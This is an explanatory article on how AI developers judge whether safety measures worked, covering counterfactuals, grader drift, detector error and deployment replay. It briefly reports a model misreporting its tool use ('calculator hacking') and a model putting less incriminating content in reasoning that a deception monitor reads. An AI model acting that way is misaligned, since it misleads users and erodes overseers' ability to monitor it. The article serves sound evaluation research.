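# Deployment records and the retrospective evaluation of AI safeguards

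## What would show that a safety measure worked?

Retrospective evaluation of an AI safeguard means estimating, after its introduction, whether it reduced harm. A safeguard here is any change to a deployed system meant to reduce harm, such as retraining the model, filtering its inputs and outputs, setting an age limit or showing a warning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes refusal training, automatic classifiers, identity checks and staged release among the measures its members use or study, and notes that developers typically layer several. Judging a safeguard later depends on the deployment record, which is whatever someone kept about the system in use: what changed and when, which users the change reached, what happened next, and how the company measured it.

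The problem of showing that a safety measure worked is older than AI. Governments face it when they evaluate traffic laws, and hospitals face it when they evaluate new kinds of care. Both usually rely on records they kept for other purposes. Most of the vocabulary for discussing the problem comes from those fields.

### An invented case

Suppose a company runs a popular chatbot, and some people write to it during a mental health crisis, when distress overwhelms their ability to cope. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15% of active ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is about 1.2 million people at 800 million weekly users.

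In February a grader, either a person or another model, reads 10,000 crisis conversations from the invented chatbot and marks the reply as bad in 900. In March the company retrains the model to respond better. In April the grader reads 10,000 new crisis conversations and marks 600. The share of bad replies has fallen by a third, from 9% to 6%, and the company credits the retraining.

The share of bad replies is the outcome, the quantity the company wants the safeguard to change. The 10,000 conversations are the denominator, the number of chances for a bad reply. Without the denominator, the company could not tell whether bad replies fell from 900 to 600 only because fewer people wrote in.

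Whether the company is right depends on a number that nobody observed. The counterfactual is what would have happened over the same period without the safeguard, in this case the share of bad replies that the old model would have produced in April. Clarke, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the impact of healthcare interventions using routine data*, give clinicians the same rule: compare the observed outcome with the one you would have expected had nothing changed. For the users who received the new model, the effect of the safeguard is therefore the observed outcome minus the counterfactual outcome. The company subtracted February's figure instead. If C stands for the counterfactual, its sum splits into two parts:

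6% − 9% = (6% − C) + (C − 9%)

The first bracket is the effect of the retraining, and the second is the change that would have happened anyway. If C is 9%, the retraining caused the whole three-point fall. If C is 7%, it caused one point of the fall, and if C is 6%, it caused none. If C is 5%, the retraining made replies worse, because they would have improved more that month without it. A confounder is something else that changed and could explain the difference. In this kind of comparison, it introduces error by moving C away from 9%.

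### From the reply to harm in a user's life

Even if the company had C, it would have learned only about the model's replies. It retrained the model so that fewer people would come to harm, and a reply's effect on harm depends on what the user does next. The chain of outcomes starts with the reply, continues with the user's actions, such as calling a helpline, waking a friend or closing the app, and ends with what happens in the user's life, up to injury or death.

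People may prefer one safety message to another without being more likely to act on it. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial on the website of the Dutch suicide prevention helpline. The trial recruited visitors who had severe suicidal thoughts and little inclination to contact the helpline. Half received a general advisory text. The other half received a message tailored to their reason for holding back, with quotations from counsellors and a person who had sought help. People liked the tailored message better and rated themselves more likely to contact the helpline later, but 33.1% of them clicked the link to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those who saw the general text. The results are uncertain enough to be consistent with a modest benefit or a larger loss, and more than a third of participants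 left before the end. Because the helpline is anonymous, the researchers could not trace whether anyone contacted it afterwards.

People also fail to follow advice for reasons that better wording can't fix. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, describes a study of 654 callers whom an American crisis line had referred to health care. About two weeks later, 41.9% had followed the referral, including 59.6% of callers with health insurance and 35.6% of those without. The review rates the study as having a high risk of bias, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

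The first link is also difficult because a grader has to decide what a good reply is. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), participants ranked six responses to a user who discloses suicidal thoughts. Three kept the conversation going and three passed the user on to crisis resources or a person. On a score where 0 is indifference and 3 is the strongest preference for passing the user on, people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year averaged 1.30, while people with two or more markers of risk averaged 0.07. A grader who shares the first group's view would reward replies to which the people most in need of them are, on average, nearly indifferent. The ranking does not show which reply is better, because people do not always prefer what helps them.

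In medicine, an outcome that stands in for the one that matters is called a surrogate endpoint. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* recounts that some drugs that suppressed abnormal heart rhythms, a surrogate for death from heart disease, later proved to increase deaths. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* describes rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that regulators approved because it lowered blood glucose. A later trial followed 4,447 patients for about six years and found no cardiovascular benefit and more hospital admissions for heart failure. In general, trials with a surrogate as their main outcome overestimated the benefit by more than 40%. A chatbot could conceivably go wrong in a comparable way if a warmer reply kept someone talking to it who would otherwise have rung a friend. Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had turned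 to a chatbot in a crisis, and many had done so to avoid burdening others, while the mental health experts they interviewed regarded contact with other people as essential.

Most research nevertheless measures only the chatbot's reply. The main outcome in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) is the number of refusals, up to ten, after which a chatbot still recommends outside help. Its other measures also describe the chatbot's replies. The effect on users can go unmeasured outside chatbots too. Google shows helpline numbers above the results of suicide-related searches, but in 2024 *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec's Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform* could cite no published data on whether this changed helpline use.

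In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe that developers often evaluate controls on model behaviour over short interactions, while the most severe harms build up gradually. They cite the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of separate chats in which ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times. A grader who marks one reply at a time could pass many of these replies and miss the pattern.

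### Four other explanations for the fall

Even if the company cares only about replies for now, it still has to rule out other reasons for the fall from 9% to 6%. *Reforms as Experiments*, by the psychologist Donald Campbell (1969), lists nine threats to a claim that a reform caused a change. Four kinds of other explanations matter most for a chatbot.

The company may have made another change to the system in the same weeks, such as tightening a filter or rewriting the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. If the tighter filter alone would have brought bad replies down to 6%, then C is 6% and the retraining contributed nothing.

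The users or their topics may have changed, which can produce the entire fall even if the model is unchanged. Suppose the old model gives a bad reply in 15% of long, ambiguous conversations and in 5% of short, direct ones. In February, 40% of crisis conversations are long and ambiguous, so the overall rate is 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 5% = 9%. By April, after a new age limit or the end of the exam season, only 10% are, so the rate is 0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 5% = 6%.

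A change in measurement can do the same. Prussia's recorded suicides rose by 20% between 1882 and 1883, when the national civil service took over record-keeping from the local police. In *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding* (1968), Campbell and Ross use this case to warn that administrators who reform a service very often reform its record-keeping at the same time. An AI company that writes a better definition of a good crisis reply has reason to give it to its trainers and graders together. If the April grader misses a third of the replies that the February grader would have marked as bad, the measured rate of bad replies falls from 9% to 6% on identical conversations.

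The fourth explanation, a return to normal after an unusually bad spell, is the hardest to see. Connecticut had 324 road deaths in 1955, a record for the decade, and two days before Christmas its governor announced that every driver convicted of speeding would lose their licence for at least thirty days. In 1956 there were 284 deaths, and the governor claimed the crackdown had saved forty lives. Campbell and Ross pointed out that the high death toll in 1955 had probably caused the crackdown. Any number that fluctuates will tend to be lower after its highest point so far, whether or not anyone acts. The fall in 1956 was less than half the size of the previous year's rise, and the death rate fell by even more in neighbouring Rhode Island, which had no crackdown. But Connecticut's deaths kept falling for three more years while Rhode Island's rose, and a return to normal does not explain that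 well. Campbell and Ross found "no unequivocal proof" that the crackdown was responsible, though a year later Campbell leaned towards the view that it had some benefit.

A chatbot company is likewise most likely to retrain its model after a scandal or an alarming month. If the rate of bad replies had stayed around 7% for a year and peaked at 9% in February, the best guess for C is about 7%. The same applies to individual users. Clarke and colleagues describe older patients whose hospital visits fell after they joined a service, perhaps only because they had joined just after a health crisis that would have passed anyway. People who write to a chatbot on their worst night will, on average, be somewhat better a week later, regardless of what it replied.

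A significance test does not help with any of these, because chance is the only item on Campbell's list that it addresses. With 10,000 conversations in each month, a fall of three points is about eight times its standard error, so the random choice of conversations cannot plausibly account for it.

### Why tests before release leave the question open

Companies test safeguards before releasing them. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) ask developers to publish results both for a version of the model that refuses nothing and for the version with its safeguards in place. If both versions face the same questions and the same grader, a difference in results cannot come from changes in users, topics or measurement, or from a return to normal after an unusually bad month. Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely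 report both sets of results. Because companies also keep the unprotected versions private, the researchers tested released models instead. They put 39 dangerous chemistry questions to four models from 2024. Three complied with 10–15% of the questions, while GPT-4o complied with about half.

Results like these show how models answer a chosen set of questions. A safeguard's effect in deployment also depends on production traffic (the real conversations and tasks that users bring) and on how users respond when the system changes. Some will rephrase a refused request or take it to another product. Bowen and colleagues accept that tests of the protected version give only a lower bound on the harm a determined attacker could do, since new ways around the safeguards keep appearing. The Frontier Model Forum likewise cautions that findings may depend heavily on how closely the test resembles real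 deployment. For the invented company, a pre-release test could show that the new model answers a fixed set of crisis messages better than the old one, but not how often the people who wrote in April received a better reply than they otherwise would have, or what they did afterwards.

### Randomised release, and what remains without it

The cleanest way to estimate C is to assign the safeguard at random. In March the company could have given the new model to a random part of its users and kept the others on the old one for a few weeks, as a holdback group. In April both groups would have experienced the same news and season, with the same filter and grader, so the rate in the holdback group would have directly estimated C. Clarke and colleagues note that in large enough samples randomisation balances even characteristics that nobody has recorded. They add that it can be impractical or unethical,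 and a company may well hesitate to withhold what it believes to be a better reply from people in danger. Randomisation also doesn't let researchers observe outcomes further along the chain. In the Dutch trial, which was randomised, researchers still couldn't follow participants after they left the website.

Researchers can also randomize within a single task. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as a shop's order database. They argue that fixed benchmarks reveal little about the value of intervening during deployment, because the benefit depends on the situation and on what the agent does next. In their experiments, each time the agent proposed a certain kind of action, the software randomly decided whether a reviewer would check it first. It recorded the history up to that point, the random choice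 and the final outcome. Review helped with several kinds of order handling, while in a second test environment its effect varied with the agent and the ability being tested. The customers were simulated, so the results are weak evidence about any real shop, but the method doesn't require access to the model's internals and could be used on production traffic.

Usually the safeguard was not assigned at random, so evaluators have to use retrospective designs, which build a substitute for C out of existing records. An interrupted time series projects the earlier trend forward and compares it with what was observed after the change. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in a group that the safeguard did not reach from the change in the group that it did. Both rely on assumptions that randomisation would have made unnecessary. Campbell advised evaluators to randomise where possible and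 otherwise to use such designs self-critically. He thought a rival explanation counts against a result only if it is plausible in the particular case, so the evaluator's job is to think of the plausible ones and look for data that would expose them, such as weather records for a year with few road accidents.

An evaluator can use those data only if someone recorded and kept them. Campbell and Ross could compare 1956 with the five years before it, and Connecticut with four of its neighbours, because all five states had been counting road deaths since long before the crackdown. If the chatbot company deleted its February conversations in March and kept no dated list of its changes, an evaluator who arrives in the summer has only two percentages and cannot estimate C.

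## What do the labs' own before-and-after figures show?

In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5, to respond better to people in distress. According to *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which OpenAI published on 27 October, replies that fell short of the company's guidelines became 65% to 80% less common after the update.

The guidelines, which OpenAI calls taxonomies, describe good and bad replies in three kinds of conversation: those with signs of psychosis or mania, those about suicide and self-harm, and those in which a user seems to be growing dependent on the chatbot. To judge the update, the company estimated its effect in production traffic, asked psychiatrists and psychologists to rate replies to difficult conversations, and ran an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each topic.

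| Topic | Fall in bad replies in production traffic, against August's GPT-5 | Fall in bad replies as rated by clinicians, against GPT-4o | Good replies in the automated test, August's GPT-5 → new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 39% (677 replies) | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (630 replies) | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% (507 replies) | 50% → 97% |

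### Three measurements, two baselines

OpenAI measured the change in production traffic against the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August, while the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model. If August's GPT-5 was already better than GPT-4o, the clinicians would probably have found larger falls, because their baseline was worse. They found smaller ones on all three topics. They may have applied a stricter standard or seen harder conversations, or August's GPT-5 may have been worse than GPT-4o on these topics. Clinicians' ratings of the August model would help to decide between these explanations, but OpenAI reported none.

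The production figure for suicide and self-harm also reflects more than the retraining, because OpenAI credits the 65% to both the improved model and additional safeguards. Its recent changes included wider access to crisis hotlines, reminders to take breaks, and a system that passes sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. The figure could still be a fair estimate of the combined effect, but nobody could use it to decide which changes to keep.

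The automated test produced the most dramatic results, but they are the weakest evidence about ordinary use. OpenAI explains in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it built the new test sets for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly. This selection has the same effect as Connecticut's record year for road deaths. A different model that was no better overall would probably score higher on these conversations, because OpenAI had not chosen them for that model's weaknesses. Failures fell by 90% or more on the two new sets, but by only 44% and 47% on two older self-harm tests. Selection would explain that gap, although the update may also have helped most with topics that OpenAI had previously worked on less.

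The clinicians provide a useful check, because OpenAI used the same taxonomies to train the model and to track its performance. They agreed with one another 71–77% of the time, though two people who each rejected a random 30% of replies would agree 58% of the time by chance (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). If clinicians misjudge both models' replies equally often, their errors make the two models look more alike than they are, so disagreement does not by itself create an apparent improvement. Bias would be a bigger problem, and OpenAI does not say whether the clinicians knew which model had written each reply, or how many of them had also written ideal replies for the company.

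It gives no margins of error either. If each model wrote half of the 677 replies about psychosis and mania, and the clinicians disliked 40% of GPT-4o's, a fall of 39% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 23% to 51%. Chance is very unlikely to explain the whole fall, but it could explain the differences between 39%, 42% and 52%.

All three measurements show an improvement, so the new model very probably follows OpenAI's guidelines more often than its predecessor did. The size of the change in ordinary use is much less certain. A 65% fall could mean a drop in the failure rate from 30% to 10.5% or from 2% to 0.7%, and the post does not give the starting rate in production traffic. OpenAI published a single change instead of a monthly series, so outsiders can't tell whether bad replies were already becoming rarer before October. It reported no holdback group. It also did not explain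 whether it compared different conversations from before and after the update or gave the same stored conversations to both models. The second method, known as replay, would have ruled out a change in users as the cause. None of the figures measure whether a user called a helpline or came to harm.

### The arithmetic of rare events

A detector has to find people in crisis among hundreds of millions of users before anyone can grade the replies they receive. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and warned that slight differences in measurement can change such small numbers considerably. It did not publish its detector's error rates, so the example below uses invented ones.

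Suppose the detector flags 90% of the users who show the signs (its sensitivity) and ignores 99% of everyone else (its specificity). Out of a million users, 700 show the signs, and the detector flags 630 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,300, which is 9,993 people. In total it flags 10,623 users, or about 1.06%, and only about 6% of those flagged actually show the signs.

If engineers improve the specificity to 99.5%, false alarms drop to about 4,997 and the flagged share falls by nearly half, from 1.06% to 0.56%, although nothing about the users has changed. If instead the detector stayed the same and the number of users in real trouble halved, the flagged share would fall only to 1.03%. A reader who saw only the flagged shares would wrongly conclude that the number of users in trouble had fallen more in the first case.

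If the error rates are known, there is a standard correction, which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Let p be the true prevalence, q the flagged share, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The flagged share is the sum of the correct flags and the false alarms:

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, (0.010623 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) gives the true prevalence of 0.07%. The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it, and for rare events those rates have to be extremely precise. If the evaluator believes the specificity is 98.95% when it is really 99%, the formula gives a prevalence of 0.014%. If the evaluator believes it is 99.05%, the formula gives 0.126%, nine times as much. To estimate the specificity to within 0.05 percentage points, the evaluator would have to check about 150,000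 unaffected users by hand.

Changes in prevalence are easier to estimate than prevalence itself, provided the detector's error rates stay the same. The false alarms then largely cancel out, and the change in the flagged share equals the change in true prevalence multiplied by (Se + Sp − 1), which is 0.89 here. An evaluator can therefore learn whether a problem is growing without knowing the exact specificity.

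Detector errors can also distort figures about the quality of replies. Suppose the model replies badly to 20% of the users who really show the signs and to 1% of those flagged by mistake. With the first detector, 2.1% of flagged users would receive a bad reply. With the better detector, the figure would be 3.1%, because fewer of the flagged users would be false alarms. The measured failure rate would rise by almost half, even though the model and the users were the same. OpenAI has not said whether it used one detector throughout, or how it dealt with false alarms when it estimated the falls of 65% and 80%.

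### Calls for regular figures

OpenAI cautioned in the same post that its tools change over time, so later measurements may not be directly comparable with these. In a critique published a week later, Georgetown Law (2025) objected to this warning and to the lack of a detailed method or any promise of regular updates. It argued that occasional snapshots using measures the company had chosen cannot show whether harm is declining, and asked for consistent criteria and measurements over time. It also questioned why OpenAI had left out problems such as substance abuse, and how independent the clinicians were.

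Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021, called for recurring data in a New York Times essay, which DT Next also ran as *Moral hazard*. He argues that AI companies must show they can manage today's risks if the public is to trust them with more powerful technology.

Regular figures would help only if readers could tell a change in the world from a change in the detector. OpenAI has good reason to keep improving its detector, since a better one finds more people in danger. It could keep the figures comparable by running the old and new versions side by side for a time and publishing both results.

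OpenAI's next two updates on the subject did not repeat the production measurement. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, mentions new tests with simulated conversations but gives no results. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), from May, gives results from internal tests only. In long conversations, performance on safe replies improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Readers can't compare these figures with the earlier ones, which measured the fall in bad replies. A 50% rise in safe replies could mean a rise from 60% to 90%, which cuts bad replies by three quarters, or from 20% to 30%, which cuts them by an eighth.

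On 30 October 2026 OpenAI promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, covering violence prevention, other community safety issues and the effectiveness of its safeguards. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company has not listed the measures it will include. It is therefore unclear whether the report will update the 2025 figures on psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance.

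The announcement contained one new number, which is hard to interpret. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 and said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo notes that the company gave no figure for earlier quarters and no denominator, and that it supported the claim with links to two news stories. Referrals could rise because more users were planning violence, but also because ChatGPT had more users, the detector improved or reviewers lowered their threshold.

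The timing of new safeguards will complicate the first report. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) describes several that OpenAI planned to start introducing within weeks of the announcement. ChatGPT would give all users less detail about past mass attacks and teenagers less practical information about weapons, and it would be able to end chats in which someone fixates on violence. On that schedule, the changes begin late in the six months that the report covers. A single six-month total would combine at least four months without the new limits and a shorter period with some of them. Readers would need monthly figures and the date of each change to separate the two.

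### A year of Claude conversations

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published a trend covering about a year, though it was not testing a particular safeguard. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which the chatbot could disempower the user by leaving them with false beliefs, taking over their moral judgments, or taking over decisions that should reflect their own values. In a severe case, the chatbot might confirm a user's delusion that the government is plotting against them.

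The researchers first analysed about 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 with a privacy-preserving tool. One model filtered out conversations unlikely to be relevant, and a second rated the remaining 110,233 on a scale from none to severe. Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of all conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, the model found signs that the user had come to believe something false or acted on it.

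Sharma and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.045% to 0.052% for that last figure, but the interval covers only sampling error, not the classifier's mistakes. To check the main ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. The model chose the same level in 74% of the 350 cases and came within one level in 96%. That agreement is respectable, but 50 conversations are far too few to test how well the model detects such rare events. Even if the model had raised no false alarm in 50 harmless conversations, its true false-alarm rate could still be almost 6%, many times the 0.076% it was measuring. The first filter probably removes many potential false alarms, though in a separate check it also discarded about 12% of the conversations that the second model would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. The researchers advise against treating their results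 as precise estimates.

The researchers had to use different data for the trend because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. It keeps conversations longer when a user has given a reply a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the researchers sampled more than 500,000 of these from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. They applied the same classification method to the whole period, so a change of classifier cannot explain the trend. The share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

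Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, though it came soon after. The increase unfolded over several months, whereas a change caused by the release alone should have appeared at once. Users did turn more often to risky topics such as relationships, but the rate also rose within those topics, so the shift in topics cannot fully explain the increase. People may also have become more willing to confide in Claude as they got used to it.

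Another possibility is that different people were leaving ratings. Suppose that out of every 100 rated conversations, four show disempowerment potential and 40 are complaints about failed tasks. If a more capable model halves the complaints, 80 rated conversations remain, and the same four make up 5% instead of 4%, which raises the measured rate by a quarter. Ratings are also a poor guide to whether a reply was good for the user, since conversations with disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average. A company that judged its safeguards by user approval could mistake a successful one for a failure.

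A random sample of ordinary conversations from each month would have shown whether the trend came from changes in who left ratings, but the ordinary conversations from early in the period were no longer available when the researchers looked.

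## Did the model change, or the users, or the measurement?

The recorded rate of bad replies can rise or fall because the model changed, users brought different conversations, or the grader's standard shifted. An evaluator who kept the conversations can often separate these causes by varying one and holding the other two fixed.

### When the judges change

Human judges can become stricter without noticing. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better answer, declare a tie or vote that both are bad. They analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen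 pairs that had enough votes in both years for a direct comparison, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall, or about 1.5 points a month.

Harder questions explain little of this. Adjusting for the prompts' language, difficulty and length lowered the estimate only to 1.57 points, although the data did not include the prompts themselves, so what people asked may have changed in subtler ways. Voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month, using an identifier derived from their network address, also became harsher, by 1.90 points a month. In 2024, people who did choose a winner picked the stronger model as often as before. The most likely explanation is that voters had come to expect more as other models improved.

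A redesigned voting page could also have led more people to press the "both are bad" button. The code behind Arena is public, and its history lists 56 dated changes to the page during the period, eleven of which altered at least 50 lines. If redesigns caused the rise, the share of these votes should have jumped when the page changed and stayed level in between. Chen and colleagues therefore allowed for a jump at each change and measured the trend only between changes. The share rose by 2.61 points a month between the major changes and by 1.03 between changes of any size. The jumps at the major changes averaged 1.6 points, the same as at 36 placebo dates chosen for comparison. The page is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, though the lower estimate means it may have contributed. The dates show when programmers saved each change, which may not be when visitors first saw it.

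At 1.71 points a month, rising standards would hide a three-point improvement in less than two months. Trained graders with written rules may drift more slowly than Arena's volunteers, but a company can check whether its own graders do. Of the eighteen unchanged models with the most votes, seventeen appeared to be getting worse, and the average trend across all eighteen was 1.40 points a month. When Chen and colleagues subtracted from each model's trend the drift they had measured on pairs without that model, the average fell to 0.19. A company could get an even more reliable reference by including the same old replies in every batch its graders read, because any change in the marks on those replies would come from the graders.

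A change of reviewers can shift scores just as a change of standards can. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, examined 2,611 recordings of job interviews conducted by an AI agent at the recruitment firm micro1. A reviewer who joined in May 2026 scored the same batches of interviews 0.79 standard deviations lower than the existing reviewer. From March to August, the raw scores rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, but after adjustment for reviewer they rose by 0.102. The adjustment was possible because the existing reviewer had scored every batch and the new one had also scored nine of them. This overlap can't show whether both reviewers grew stricter together, so the fixed replies are still useful.

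### Frozen graders and regrading

AI companies now use models for much of their grading. These models don't tire or come to expect more, but companies replace them, and Zhang and Esposito argue that each new version is in effect a new reviewer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with its own, because policies, graders and test sets change over time.

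A frozen grader avoids this problem by keeping the same model version, instructions and settings throughout. If the company later builds a better grader, it can regrade the replies from both periods, but only if it stored the replies themselves and not just a count, such as 900 bad replies out of 10,000.

Freezing a grader makes it consistent but doesn't correct its mistakes, which matter most when the behaviour is rare. A frozen grader can also become less accurate as the models it grades change. Some of OpenAI's graders look for deception by reading the model's private reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information there. A frozen grader could therefore count fewer deceptions in a model that deceives just as often.

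### Replaying conversations with another model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, developed a form of replay at OpenAI to forecast how a new model will behave. It has five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close to production as possible.
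3. Search these replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and add any that matter to the list of categories.
4. Freeze a grader for each category and count how often it flags a reply. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

In the researchers' notation, X → Y means that model X answers conversations that users had with model Y. For example, 5.4 → 5.2 means that GPT-5.4 replies to conversations from when GPT-5.2 was deployed. For a category c of misbehaviour, r_c(X → Y) is the rate in the simulation, and r_c(X) is the rate in production once users have model X.

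A forecast can be wrong because the simulation was unrealistic or because users' conversations changed after the release. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations separates these two causes.

| Comparison | What differs | What a gap measures |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4 → 5.4 and GPT-5.4 in production | The setup | How unrealistic the simulation is |
| 5.4 → 5.2 and 5.4 → 5.4 | The conversations | The effect of changed traffic |
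| 5.4 → 5.2 and GPT-5.4 in production | Both | The full error of the forecast |

If errors are expressed as ratios, the full error is the product of the other two:

r_c(5.4 → 5.2) / r_c(5.4) = [r_c(5.4 → 5.2) / r_c(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r_c(5.4 → 5.4) / r_c(5.4)]

The two can partly cancel, so a good forecast doesn't prove that the simulation was realistic.

In simulations on the same GPT-5.2 traffic, the rate of hateful content was 14.3 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 and 25.1 for GPT-5.4. The production rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0. Only the model differed between the two simulations, so the new model probably accounts for much of the production increase, though not necessarily all of it.

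### How well the forecasts did

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tools. For GPT-5.4, they registered their hypotheses before release. They improved the simulation and revised the forecasts after release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the production results. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

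They compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which use real prompts that earlier models had answered badly. When a category's production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases (12 of 13) and the existing tests in 54% (7 of 13). Three of the existing tests' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had given a bad reply in those tests, so they could not predict a direction. For smaller changes, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the existing tests in 9.

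The size of the forecasts was less reliable. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7. The researchers' first registered hypothesis was that the simulation would beat a forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but the data did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories but did not do better on the average score the researchers had chosen in advance. It came closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, and in only 3 of the other 9.

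The simulation's worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the production rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a fall when the rate in fact rose. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the production system. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging for replay in general, because engineers can reduce such errors by making the simulation more realistic, whereas they have no way to stop users from changing.

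In the same data, the rate of misbehaviour in the typical category varied more within a release than it changed between releases. The reverse was true only for the largest changes. A company that compared one week of data from the old model with one week from the new could therefore mistake ordinary variation for the effect of a safeguard.

The cause of the variation is hard to identify because OpenAI also updated the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) and made other adjustments during each release. Some of the variation may be a real effect of those updates, including any that were themselves safeguards, and some may be chance. The researchers had about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5's fourteen weeks in service, or about 14,000 a week. In a weekly sample of that size, a fault that occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies would appear only once or twice. A dated list of system-prompt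 updates would let an evaluator check whether changes in the rate coincided with them.

### Running the method backwards

Williams and colleagues used old conversations to predict a new model's behaviour. An evaluator can also run an old model on recent conversations to estimate what would have happened without a past safeguard.

If the company in the invented case kept its old model, it can estimate the counterfactual, C, by giving that model a sample of April's conversations and grading the replies with April's grader. If 7% of those replies are bad, the retraining accounts for only one percentage point of the fall from 9% to 6%.

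The company should also replay the new model on the same conversations. If that replay gives 8% when the recorded rate was 6%, something in the setup is making replies worse, and it has probably affected the old model's 7% as well. Comparing the two replays is safer than comparing a replay with the record because both replays use the same flawed setup, although a flaw can affect one model more than the other.

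Replay can test filters as well as models. In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) used 150,454 real inputs from two days of traffic to compare filtering both the user's message and the model's reply with filtering the reply alone. Removing the input filter reduced the share of conversations that ended in a block from 0.1489% to 0.1143%, or about 52 fewer blocks. The harmful share of the replies that users would have seen rose from 0.0785% to 0.0798%, or about two more harmful replies. On a benchmark of 1,250 prompts written to include many harmful ones, the same change raised the harmful share from 2.00% to 2.65%. The benchmark alone would have made the input filter look far more useful than it was on those two days. However, an automatic grader labeled all the real traffic for harm, because privacy rules barred staff from reading it, and a difference of two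 replies is too small to trust without a human check.

### Keeping the old model

This works only if the old version can still run. The company has to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), system prompt, filters, settings and tools, because a change to any of these can change the replies.

A model's name is not enough to identify a version. Zhang and Esposito point out that a supplier can update the model it serves under a fixed name. Hu and colleagues recorded several of their models by such names, and caution that regenerating the replies later may give different results. OpenAI notes that its own figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. A reader who wants to know how much a safeguard improved on the original release therefore can't assume that the column with the old model's name describes that release.

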